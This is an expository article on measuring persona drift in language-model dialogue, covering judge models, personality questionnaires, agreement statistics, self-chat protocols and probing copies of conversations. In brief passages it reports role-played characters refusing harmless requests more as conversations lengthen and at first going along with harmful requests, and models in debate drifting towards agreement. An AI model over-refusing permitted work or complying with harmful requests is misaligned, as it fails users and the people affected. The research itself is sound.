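# Measuring character consistency in language-model dialogue with judges and repeated questionnaires

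## What a consistency score compares

Character consistency is the degree to which a large language model maintains the same character throughout a conversation. The character may be a role set by the opening instructions, such as a Socratic tutor or a depressed patient, or the default assistant that a company trained the model to present. Researchers call the character's facts, traits and manner of speaking a persona, and they use the term persona drift when the persona changes systematically as the conversation gets longer. Drift matters because models now stand in for patients, students and survey respondents. For example, a simulated patient whose depression disappears halfway through an interview is of little use to a trainee therapist. To measure drift, researchers generate a conversation, question the model at chosen points or select passages it wrote, and score the result with a second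 model or a personality questionnaire.

In an invented example, the instructions describe Ruth Calder, a retired ship's engineer from Aberdeen who is curt and slow to trust anyone. A user first asks whether she misses the work, and the model replies as Ruth, "Thirty-one years below deck. No. What do you want?" Sixty rounds later (a round is one turn by each speaker), the user asks what she did for a living, and the model replies, "What a lovely question! I spent thirty-one years below deck as a ship's engineer, and I'd be delighted to share what I learned." Ruth's job and years of service are unchanged, but she no longer sounds curt or distrustful.

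Whether the late reply counts as consistent depends on what it is compared with. It can be compared with the persona description, the character's own earlier statements, the character's previous answer to the same question, or the baseline, which is the same model with no persona assigned.

### Four comparisons

Ruth's late reply fits only part of her description. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's text, to mark each line of dialogue as consistent with the description or not. One failure they cite is a patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single turn. Two judges could notice the same things about Ruth's reply and still mark it differently, because one yes-or-no verdict has to cover both biography and temperament. In *Persistent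 Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) use a judge that gives separate five-point ratings for knowledge, style and staying in character, in the narrow sense of never mentioning, for instance, being a language model. Ruth's reply would score well on knowledge and staying in character but badly on style.

Descriptions are short, so in a long conversation a character soon has to invent details. Suppose Ruth mentions a brother in Leith in round 12 and calls herself an only child in round 40. If her description doesn't mention siblings, the contradiction shows only when her statements are compared with each other. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example, in which a simulated patient denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin. Its method questions characters about topics such as age, work and family, and deliberately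 leaves out speaking style, preferences and personality. Kim, Im and colleagues argue that people vary their tone with the setting, and that someone can be extroverted and still prefer to stay at home without contradicting anything.

Kim and colleagues also repeat their opening questions at the end of the session and count how many answers match. The earlier answers are still in the model's context, so it could get a perfect score by copying them. Some characters still gave different answers, and one changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944. The 63 people who went through the same interrogation scored 0.94 out of 1. They lost points because some gave replies such as "I already answered that", which the scoring model counted as mismatches.

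These three comparisons can show that a character has changed, but not what it is changing into. To find that out, Luz de Araujo and colleagues put the model without a persona through the same kinds of conversation, as a baseline. Over successive rounds, the characters' personality scores moved away from the scores that fit those characters and towards the baseline's, especially in conversations made up of practical tasks. Ruth's exclamation marks suggest that she was also moving towards the baseline. The baseline has to go through a long conversation too, because length also affects it. In the task conversations, the quality of answers to general instructions first rose and then fell, both with and without a persona. Someone who had tested only the characters could easily have blamed the persona for the fall.

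### The parts of a protocol

After choosing a comparison, researchers must still choose the conversation, what to score, and the scorer. They can score either a passage from the conversation or the model's answer to a probe, a fixed test question asked at a chosen point. Changing any one of these choices can change the result, as an experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues illustrates. They generated conversations of more than 100 rounds in which seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The user interviewed the character about itself in half of the conversations and made ordinary requests in the other half, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

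Ratings of the characters' lines fell in both kinds of conversation, but they fell further in the one with ordinary requests than in the interview. A study using only interviews would therefore have measured less drift. Other researchers use self-chat, in which two instances of a language model talk to each other. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that this mixes the effect of conversation length with the effect of the two models influencing each other.

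The choice of what to score matters as much. In the same study, the characters' answers to role-specific requests, such as questions about their background or expertise, also declined in quality, but the kind of conversation made no significant difference. So the claim that characters decline faster during practical tasks holds for their lines in the conversation and their personality scores, but not for their answers to role-specific questions.

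The scorer adds its own errors. In this experiment, a small open judge model scored most measures, and one of the researchers checked it by rating 250 outputs by hand. An agreeableness score of 2.6 is neither good nor bad until it is compared with another score, which might be the character's target of 1.5, its first-round score of 2.6, or the bare model's score of 4.

### Traits, reliability and validity

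Personality scores of this sort, and the vocabulary for judging them, come from psychology. The Big Five are five dimensions on which people's personalities vary by degree: openness (curiosity, willingness to entertain new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control), extraversion (sociability, boldness), agreeableness (kindness, trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low moods). A personality inventory measures them with short statements, or items, that the respondent rates, typically from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. One item, from the short form reproduced in *Emotion recognition and extraversion of medical students*, is "Can be cold and aloof". Ruth should give it a 5. A fixed key reverses ratings where necessary and combines them into a score for each trait. The score is a self-report if the model fills in the questionnaire itself, and an observer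 rating if a judge or a person rates what the model wrote.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when one repeats it under equivalent conditions. It comes in several kinds.

Test-retest reliability is agreement between two administrations of the same test. For the 44-item Big Five Inventory, *Interaction of Physical Activity and Personality in the Subjective Wellbeing*, a study of older adults, cites values between 0.80 and 0.90 in people over three months. Such an interval is not meaningful for a model that starts every session afresh, so Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, redefines the term as agreement between independent runs with the same prompt and settings. This measures the scatter in the model's answers. The check is still needed when the temperature, the parameter that governs random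 choice of words, is set to zero, because rounding in the hardware and silent updates by the provider can still change the output.

Parallel forms are versions of a test that differ in wording and should give the same score. For a model, the forms can differ in something as small as the answer labels. By Lin's test, if changing the labels from "(A), (B)" to "1., 2." changes the result substantially, the instrument is measuring features of the prompt.

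Internal consistency is the degree to which the items for one trait agree with each other. Someone who claims to be reserved, for example, should not also claim to be outgoing. (Kim and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, the absence of self-contradiction in an interview.) Models often score very well on this measure. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) report many results above 0.8 on Cronbach's alpha, the usual index, alongside poor agreement between parallel forms. Lin suspects that very high values can come from a model writing one coherent story across the page instead of answering each item separately. That would explain why the two results occur together, since a new wording could lead the model to write a different story.

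Psychologists assume that people's traits are fairly stable, so they treat low reliability as evidence against the questionnaire. Ye and colleagues point out that with a model, either the questionnaire or the respondent may be the cause. If Ruth's score is unstable, the test may be badly worded or Ruth may be unstable, and giving the test once isn't enough to determine which.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability does not guarantee validity. Suppose the model, still instructed to be Ruth, rates "can be cold and aloof" a 5 every time while it keeps writing warm, cheerful replies. The self-report is perfectly reliable, but it is worthless as a measure of how Ruth behaves in conversation. It may still be a fair measure of whether the model can retrieve its instructions.

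### Agreement between scorers

Before trusting a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. The obvious figure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which the two give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters who both say "in character" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

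κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater answered yes or no at random, in the same proportions as their actual verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use made-up tables of 100 cases to show how much the two figures can differ. Three of their tables appear below, with the cases treated here as 100 turns that a person and a judge each label as in or out of character.

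| | Both say "in" | Person "in", judge "out" | Person "out", judge "in" | Both say "out" | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lopsided | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Very lopsided | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the lopsided case, the person says "in" 90 times and the judge 85 times. Expected chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, so kappa is 0.07 / 0.22, or 0.32. Statisticians call this a paradox, and Shankar and Bangdiwala credit its description to Feinstein and Cicchetti. They treat it as a defect of kappa and prefer indices that stay close to the observed agreement when one category dominates, such as Gwet's AC1 in the last column.

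There is a good case for taking the low figure seriously in research on drift, because the rare out-of-character turns are the ones that matter. In the lopsided case, the person found ten of these turns, while the judge caught only five of them and raised ten false alarms. An AC1 of 0.81 does not reveal these errors. Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy, reporting agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately, would show how poorly the judge agreed with the person on out-of-character turns.

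The choice of agreement index also makes studies hard to compare. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 between their judge and the human rater. Kim and colleagues chose AC1 because their verdicts are unevenly distributed, and report 0.83 between their scoring model and human annotators, and 0.89 among the annotators. Because the two studies use different indices, these figures do not show that the second judge is better.

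The usual index for scores on a scale is the intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. The value is near 1 when the differences between characters are large and the scatter within each character's scores is small, and 0.5 or less when the scatter is at least as large as the differences. The index has a "consistency" version and an "absolute agreement" version. The name of the first is misleading, because that version ignores any shift that all the scores share. Suppose three characters score 1, 2 and 3 for agreeableness at the start and 2, 3 and 4 after fifty rounds. Each has become one point more agreeable, yet the consistency version is a perfect 1, while absolute agreement is 0.67. If all characters drift towards the same friendly assistant, the consistency version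 can fail to reflect the drift.

### Drift, noise and good reasons to change

A drift study looks for a shift in scores between two occasions, which a reliability study treats as a nuisance. Liljequist and colleagues call this shift bias and separate it from random error. Both kinds of study use the same arithmetic, and both require knowing the size of the random error first. If ten runs of the same test at the start give Ruth agreeableness scores from 1.5 to 2.7, then a score of 2.6 after fifty rounds is unremarkable, even if her first score was 2.0. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test at each point, over several conversations, before they can claim a trend.

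Kim and colleagues check whether the conversation causes the inconsistency by asking the same biographical questions in new sessions, with nothing before them. Characters on the commercial service Character.ai gave matching answers 46% of the time within a session and only 55% of the time across new ones, so most of their instability was there before any long conversation began. The conversation may explain the remaining nine points, but the difference is too small to rely on with only ten characters that varied widely.

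A character can be played badly even when a lack of drift is real and well measured. If the model had played Ruth as cheerful from the first line, she would have stayed consistent with her earlier statements, but the portrayal would have been wrong throughout. A character can also avoid contradiction by saying very little. The simulator that Abdulhai and colleagues trained for consistency scored 0.96 for freedom from contradiction in Kim and colleagues' interrogation, but gave a substantive reply to only 20% of the questions. The interrogation was, however, unlike the chats, lessons and counselling sessions it was trained on. Drift can also be an improvement. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the characters were at first more willing than the baseline to go along with harmful requests, but refused more of them as the persona faded.

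A character can also change for good reason. If the user had spent those sixty rounds winning Ruth's trust, some warmth at the end would be good characterisation, but a judge that sees only her description and her last line would mark it down. To tell growth from drift, the scorer needs the conversation in between, or the researcher needs a conversation that gives the character little or no reason to change, such as a series of requests for shortbread recipes.

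## Testing a character in self-chat between two models

Testing a character over many rounds requires a conversation partner. In self-chat, a second model fills that role, so a small team can generate hundreds of conversations in which each message answers the one before. *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind. In it, two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, and short computer programs score one of them, without human raters or an LLM judge.

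### The protocol

Each copy of the model receives its own system prompt, the text that a developer places before the first message to tell the model how to behave. The copy under test is the agent, and its partner, the other copy, stands in for a human user. A test also needs an opening line for the partner, a probe for the agent, and a scoring function that rates the agent's answer from 0 to 1. In Li and colleagues' example, the agent's prompt is "Always reply in French", while the partner's prompt describes it as very happy and asks for lots of joy in every response.

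1. The partner opens with "What's your take on celebrity culture?" and the agent answers. A program passes each reply to the other copy until the conversation has eight rounds.
2. The program returns to round 1 and replaces the partner's message with the probe, "What do you do in London as a tourist?" The agent answers with nothing but its system prompt in front of the question.
3. The program does the same at every later round. At round 5, for example, the agent has its system prompt and the first four rounds in its context, followed by the question about London.
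4. The scoring function rates each of the eight answers.

If s is the agent's system prompt, a and b are the partner's and agent's messages, and p is the probe, the score at round i is f(b′ᵢ), where b′ᵢ is the agent's answer to the sequence

s, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, p

The first score comes before any conversation, and the eighth comes after seven rounds. The probe and its answer never enter the conversation, so a French reply to the probe at round 3 cannot prompt the agent to speak French at round 4.

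The function for the French prompt runs the answer through a language detector and returns the detector's confidence that the text is French. In a made-up run, the first answer is "Je visite la Tour de Londres" and scores 0.99, and the last is "Bonjour! I'd love to see the Tower of London!" and scores 0.10. Because the score is the detector's confidence rather than the share of words in French, an answer half in French and half in English may not score 0.5.

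Functions like this are deterministic, so the same answer always gets the same score. Anyone with the same versions of the software can reproduce the scoring years later, which is not true of a judge that a company may update or withdraw. The answers still vary because they were generated at temperature 1.0, so Li and colleagues averaged over many conversations.

These functions are precise, but each checks only one narrow thing. A reply in fluent French that ignores the question would score as well as a sensible one. Ruth Calder, the curt ship's engineer, would be hard to score with such functions. A function could search for the word "Aberdeen", count exclamation marks or measure the length of her replies, but it could not tell a distrustful answer from a merely short one.

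### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own probe and function, in five categories. The table gives a prompt for each category.

| Category | System prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | Be an old lady from the southern United States | Pick a favourite phrase from a list that includes "Bless your heart" and "Fancy a cuppa" |
| Character | Be a cat that only meows and purrs | What do you do in London as a tourist? |
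| Answer format | Respond in exactly ten words | What do you do in London as a tourist? |
| Memorised facts | The user's name is Sophie | What is my name? |
| Language | Always reply in French | What do you do in London as a tourist? |

They then drew 200 random pairs of prompts and ran a conversation for each on LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The agents' average score fell over the eight rounds. In a second set of 200 pairs, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k followed its prompts better, but its score still dropped by 10%. Both models are long out of date, so these results are evidence of a decline in 2023 models but are a poor guide to how fast current models drift.

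The benchmark measures how well a model keeps following an opening instruction, so its results are also less informative about character than the word "persona" in the title suggests. Character is only one of the five categories, and the reported decline averages over all of them. Some multiple-choice prompts describe people too, such as a finance trader whose favourite school subject the model has to pick, but only in a sentence or two. An instruction to write in capital letters has no biography or temperament that could become inconsistent in the way Ruth's did. The published version of the paper is titled *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, which suggests that Li and colleagues reached the same view.

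The benchmark also cannot rank individual prompts with any confidence, because each of the 100 prompts served as the agent's instruction in only about two of the 200 conversations.

Li and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the opening instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention (how heavily it weights each part of the earlier text) as the partner's messages accumulate. They observed this decrease in a smaller model of the same family, but they present its link to drift as a hypothesis, because the two occurring together does not show that one causes the other.

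### The partner's instruction

Li and colleagues also tested whether the agent would pick up its partner's persona. They gave the agent the partner's probe and scored the answer with the partner's function. In the worked example, the probe is the same question about London, but the function now checks for joy and ignores the language. To their surprise, these scores rose over the rounds, as if the agent were gradually adopting an instruction it had never received.

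An agent could score higher on its partner's function by imitating the partner or by going back to its own default behaviour. Imitation is the more obvious explanation, since the partner's cheerful messages fill more and more of the agent's context. But two of the 100 prompts give the model a name, Llama 2 in one and GPT-5 in the other. Suppose the agent has the GPT-5 prompt and the partner has the Llama 2 prompt. If the agent's instruction fades and it correctly names itself as Llama 2, it will appear to have copied its partner when it has only gone back to its default answer. The same could happen with joy, because chatbots tend to be cheerful without instructions. A fairer test of imitation would also score the agent for joy after conversations with a partner that had no instruction to be joyful, and count only the difference between the two scores.

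Li and colleagues ran conversations in which the partner had an empty system prompt, to test whether the partner's odd way of talking was causing the agent's decline. The decline still occurred, so drift does not require a partner with a competing instruction, although such a partner may well make it worse.

Emptying the prompt does not remove the partner's influence, however. In the French example, the partner would still write to the agent in English, and the probe is in English too. An agent that slips into English at round 8 may be responding to its distance from the instruction or to the seven English messages since then. Both increase with each round, and the control with an empty prompt removes neither.

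### How two models influence each other

To see what a partner contributes, Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, changed the partner while keeping the conversation length the same. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 contested topics, including zoos, the death penalty and free college. The system prompts gave one speaker a belief in favour and the other a belief against, with reasons for each. Some debates paired two copies of one model, and others paired two different models.

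Ko and Geiping converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers calculated so that texts with similar content lie close together, and subtracted the average embedding for the topic. When models talked to copies of themselves, each model's final replies ended up in their own region, whether or not the speakers had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states that a process tends to settle into.

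With those regions as reference points, they measured how far two different models moved towards each other:

contraction = 1 − (distance between the final replies when A and B talk to each other) / (distance between the final replies when each talks to itself)

A second measure, the partnerward pull, is how far each model moves toward its partner's usual endpoint, as a fraction of the distance between their usual endpoints. Suppose that, on a single line, model A usually ends at 0 and model B at 10. If they talk to each other and end at 3 and 9, the gap has shrunk from 10 to 6, a contraction of 40%. A's pull is 0.3 and B's is 0.1, so B influenced A more than A influenced B.

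Across 17 pairings, the average contraction was 23.6%. It reached 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up no closer than they would have separately (−1.3%, with a margin of error that includes zero). GPT-4.1 nano was the most easily moved, with an average pull of 0.665, and Claude Haiku was the least, with 0.266.

The results depend on when the averaging is done. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, contraction was 44.0%, nearly double the topic-by-topic figure, and a different model seemed to have more influence in 7 of the 17 pairings. They trust the topic-by-topic figures because averaging first cancels out much of the variation between topics.

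Embedding similarity doesn't show which traits the models picked up from each other, so Ko and Geiping also had a judge model rate each turn for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku stood out for comments about the conversation itself, scoring 0.331 in debates with its own copy, against 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Other models made more of these comments when paired with Claude Haiku than with themselves. This is better evidence of imitation than the rising scores in the 2024 benchmark, because it compares the same model over the same number of turns with different partners.

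The debates also became friendlier. On a scale from −1 for outright rejection to 1 for full endorsement, agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.279 in the first three turns to 0.688 in the last three, and the score for rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061. A character whose instructions make it argumentative would look inconsistent by the end of such a conversation. Every partner in the study was a model, so it is unknown whether the character would have softened as much against a stubborn human.

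Agreement of this kind can grow as a conversation continues. Ko and Geiping recount a report by Anthropic that two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, moved in over 90% of conversations from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. They cite an explanation by the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy echoes a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, and the small increases compound. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, self-chat can lead a model into behavior that few conversations with people would produce, and a persona test run in self-chat would record severe drift.

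After each turn, the speakers rated six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle, whichever side they had been assigned, but Grok held an extreme position throughout. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. A score that measures whether a model keeps its assigned belief would count this change as drift, no matter how good the opposing arguments were.

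### A partner with no character to copy

A model can drift from its character even when its partner offers little to imitate. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek V4 Flash always played the friend, with instructions to listen, ask short questions and tell no stories of its own. Unlike in Li and colleagues' self-chat, the partner had no rival persona and was usually a different model.

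Each of the 1,200 conversations ran for 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, all four models, as judges, rated the latest passage from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms from a standard ADHD rating scale. They did not see the student's instructions. The average ratings for the symptoms add up to a score from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations that ran without interference, the mean score fell from 27.5 in the first passage to 7.6 in the last. So a strong decline also occurs in 2026 models, though the scales differ too much to compare these scores with the 2024 figures.

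The score depends on the student's story as well as on the character. A student who describes losing her homework in the first passage may spend the last one answering questions about how the group project went, and the judges would see fewer symptoms even if she were the same person. Leins and colleagues tested interventions that help to separate the two explanations. In five further sets of 200 conversations, they slipped a hidden message into the student's context, which applied to the next reply only:

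- Repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%.
- A two-sentence reminder to stick to the persona slowed it by 22 to 27%.
- An instruction written for the moment by another model, which saw the latest ratings and pointed out which symptoms had become too weak or too strong, slowed it by 87%.

When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.82 points on average in passages where the message appeared and fell by 5.19 in those where it did not. The difference is partly due to timing, because the second figure includes the steep early decline before any intervention. Even so, repeating the description had an effect almost at once, so the students hadn't simply run out of symptoms to show. This fits the idea that the original instruction had lost influence, but it doesn't prove anything about attention.

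The 87% should be treated with more caution, because the model that wrote the tailored instructions worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. It was in effect preparing the student for what the judges would look for. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their reference point is the first scored passage, not the persona description. The student had already spoken twice by that passage, so the starting score includes any drift in those two replies. Li and colleagues avoid this by running their first probe before the conversation begins.

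### Separating length from the partner

This evidence supports Luz de Araujo and colleagues' objection that self-chat mixes the effect of conversation length with the partner's influence. In the 2024 benchmark, every additional round brought another message from the partner, and the debates show that the partner's identity can matter a good deal. The partner's influence could add to the effect of length, or it could offset it, as when a partner that keeps mentioning Ruth's old ship helps to keep her in character.

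The problem is worse when researchers compare models. In self-chat each model talks to a copy of itself, so changing the model changes both sides of the conversation. gpt-3.5-turbo-16k may have kept to its prompts better than LLaMA2-chat-70B because it was the steadier agent or because it was the less distracting partner. Leins and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all four models the same listener. A fixed list of user questions also avoids it, but then the user never responds to anything the character says.

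Self-chat still has strong practical advantages. It needs no volunteers, so researchers can repeat it hundreds of times and rerun the same characters on each new model with identical openings and probes. No person has to take part in unpleasant exchanges, such as those started by the prompt in the 2024 benchmark that tells the model to insult the user in slang. Unlike a fixed list of questions, the partner also reacts to what the agent writes, so a remark in round 2 can affect round 6, as it would with a person.

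To show that conversation length causes drift, a study has to put the same character through equally long conversations with its own copy, with a different model and with fixed questions. A decline that appears in all three probably doesn't depend on the partner, while one that appears only in self-chat probably does. If the character will talk to another model in actual use, as when a simulated patient trains an automated therapist, the test should use that model as the partner and include its influence in what it measures.

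## Putting test questions to copies of a conversation

A test question that stays in the conversation becomes part of what the model reads before every later reply. If Ruth Calder says at round 10 that she doesn't trust strangers, the model can copy that answer at round 20. The answer also works as a reminder of her temperament, much like the reminders that slowed the decline of Leins and colleagues' simulated students. A full questionnaire would interfere even more, since asking 44 personality questions at each of ten points would add 440 exchanges to a conversation of about 100 rounds.

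Researchers avoid this by probing a copy of the conversation. A chat model has no memory between replies, so the program that runs the chat sends it the whole conversation with each new message. A researcher can save the text up to round 10, add the probe to the saved copy, record the answer and discard the copy. The original then continues at round 11 without the probe or its answer. Li and colleagues did this with a single question for each instruction, but the same saved text can be reused for hundreds of questions.

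### A hidden choice

Copies also let researchers ask about something the model is supposed to keep secret. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with a guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. One model, the Proposer, receives ten candidates and has to choose one without naming it, while another model asks yes-or-no questions to find out which. The candidates are things such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower in some games, and numbers between 0 and 99 in others. The 2026 paper of the same title includes numbers because they carry little meaning that could affect the result.

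After each of five turns, the program copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the Proposer for its target. If the answer stayed in the original conversation, the Proposer could read its earlier choice and would look perfectly consistent from then on.

The probe can detect changes that a reader of the conversation would miss. A reader can see the contradiction when a Proposer denies having white parts and later admits to being an Arctic bear, but may see none when it switches from the Arctic bear to the panda, because every answer so far could be true of both animals. Luo and colleagues number the candidates from 0 to 9 so that the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word) and they can read off the probability the model gives each candidate. They report how often the target changes and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities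 differs from another. The divergence can show the model's preference for a candidate weakening before its answer changes.

The drift rates ran from 17.37% to 100%, depending on the model and the game. Nothing in the conversation records a choice, so a model may be working out a new answer each time someone asks, and the rates don't show that it made a choice and then lost it. A model that picked at random from ten candidates would change its answer nine times in ten, and less often once the questions had ruled some out. The same doubt applies to anything a persona description leaves open. Until Ruth has mentioned her brother in Leith, there may be no fact about her siblings for the model to stay consistent with.

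### Dialogue conditioning

Luz de Araujo and colleagues use copies on a much larger scale, in a method they call dialogue conditioning. They first generate a complete conversation, then cut it at several points and put each of the resulting prefixes in front of every question in a test set. For a conversation of t rounds and n prefixes, the cuts fall after round

kᵢ = ⌊i × t / (n − 1)⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

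where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 102 rounds and ten prefixes, the cuts come after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102. The prefix of length 0 is an ordinary test with no conversation before the question. The score at each cut is an average over the test set:

M(k) = (1/|D|) × Σ s(f(p, hₖ, x))

Here p is the persona description, hₖ the first k rounds of the conversation, x a question from the test set D, f the model's answer and s the score for that answer. Only hₖ differs between cuts, so a change in M reflects the added history.

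Copying greatly reduces the number of long conversations needed. One of the test sets has 450 questions about safe and unsafe requests, and a single conversation can supply the history for all 4,500 answers, 450 at each of the ten cuts. Without copies, each question would need its own long conversation to keep it from affecting the others.

Each model had 36 conversations, which covered eight characters and the baseline in two kinds of conversation, each with the user's questions in two orders. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the interview questions, and the everyday requests came from PRISM, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. All seven models received the same questions, so differences between them can't come from different conversation partners, as they can in self-chat. Shuffling the questions helps separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of a difficult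 question near the end.

Two orders are still very few. The models ran at temperature 0, so each order produced one conversation per character, and anything that went wrong in that conversation could affect every answer taken from its copies. Asking 450 questions gives a precise score for that conversation but is little help in predicting how another would have gone. The averages are more reliable than the results for any one character because they cover 112 character conversations of each kind.

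### What changed over 100 rounds

A judge rated the characters' lines in the original conversations for knowledge, style and staying in character. In conversations made up of everyday requests, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews they were significantly below it only in the final rounds. From round 14 on, lines from the everyday requests were rated significantly lower than lines from the interviews.

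The evidence rules out two simple explanations. The persona description never dropped out of the context, because the longest conversations were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and every model could take in at least 131,000. The difference between interviews and everyday requests also remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations by number of tokens rather than rounds.

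Some of the difference may also come from what the user asked at that moment. The interviewer greets the character by name and asks about its childhood, while the everyday list includes "Who made you?", "What can you do?" and "What data can you access?". People wrote those questions for a chatbot, and a character that answers them as a chatbot loses marks.

The copied conversations provide a check because the test questions are the same after both kinds of history. The characters' personality scores, taken from interview-style answers, were significantly closer to the baseline's after everyday requests than after interviews. The scores also moved further from the characters' targets, but this distance generally did not differ significantly between the two histories. Answers about the character's background and expertise were already significantly worse at the first cut after the start, but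 their decline did not differ significantly between the histories either. The evidence that characters weaken faster during practical tasks therefore comes mainly from their lines in the original conversations, where the user's questions also differed.

A character's distance from the baseline can change even if the character doesn't, because the baseline can move too. Suppose HAL 9000 stays at 2 for agreeableness while the bare model falls from 4 to 3. HAL's distance from the baseline then halves, from 2 to 1. The targets are fixed, so the growing distance from them is better evidence that the characters changed.

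An analysis of word patterns, which needs no judge, supports the same conclusion. A search program found word combinations that distinguished the characters' answers from those of the baseline, the bare model. Examples were "Gaston" together with "fights" for the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and "As an AI" for the baseline. When the full conversation came before the questions, the program found 41% fewer distinctive patterns than with no conversation (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%). This shows that the two sets of answers became harder to tell apart, although Gaston's answers could still be vain without mentioning fights.

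Refusals of harmless requests fit less well with the idea that models return to their default behavior. The characters refused more of these requests than the baseline did, and in the interviews they refused more as the conversation got longer. When Gemma 3, an open model from Google, played the witch Mary Sibley, it at first helped to stage a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused.

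Larger models lost less of the character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues sorted the seven models into three size classes and estimated how much each step up reduced the decline between the first and last cuts. They measured the decline in win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the character's answer to a reference answer. For questions about the character's background, each step up reduced the decline by an estimated 17.9 points (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 23.0). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still declined, was the only model in the top class, so the estimated effect of size includes the effect of any other differences between it and the open models.

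### How far to trust the scores

The kappa of 0.65 between the judge and one of the researchers is an overall figure for 250 ratings, 50 for each kind of score. It conceals large differences:

| What the judge scored | Exact agreement | Other measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' lines | 64% | 94% within one point out of five |
| Personality answers | 62% | 88% within one point out of five |
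| Questions about the character's background | 72% | Kappa 0.44 |
| General requests | 58% | Kappa 0.12 |
| Refusals | 98% | Kappa 0.96 |

The results on refusals are therefore much better supported than those on general requests, where the judge had to pick the better of two answers and agreed with the researcher only slightly more often than chance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which both answers were equally good or bad. If they are right, the errors are largely random and would tend to hide a trend rather than create one. But a judge that favored longer answers, for example, could produce the reported rise and fall in quality if the answers grew longer and then shorter over the conversation.

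### A filler conversation as the control

The baseline works because researchers can remove the persona. When they test the default assistant, there is no added persona to remove, so they need to change the conversation instead. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with real sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, tools in which a model works on a user's files and runs commands, sometimes for hours. The researchers collected 57 sessions from 29 volunteers.

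At a chosen point they copy the session and ask 25 identity probes, including "Who are you?", "Are we friends?" and "What kind of code do you find most beautiful?". The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives 3 points to a model that answers like a cautious assistant ("I don't have personal preferences") and 0 to one that states a preference outright ("Python — for the same reason it dominates ML research"). The model also answers the same probes after a filler, an artificial conversation with the same length and structure. The main measure is the difference:

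drift gap = score after the filler − score after the real session

A positive gap means that the model sounded less like the standard assistant after the real session. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on copies of one 9,643-message session, using mainly the five probes about coding. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. The table shows five of the 23.

| Model | After the filler | After the real session | Drift gap |
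|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

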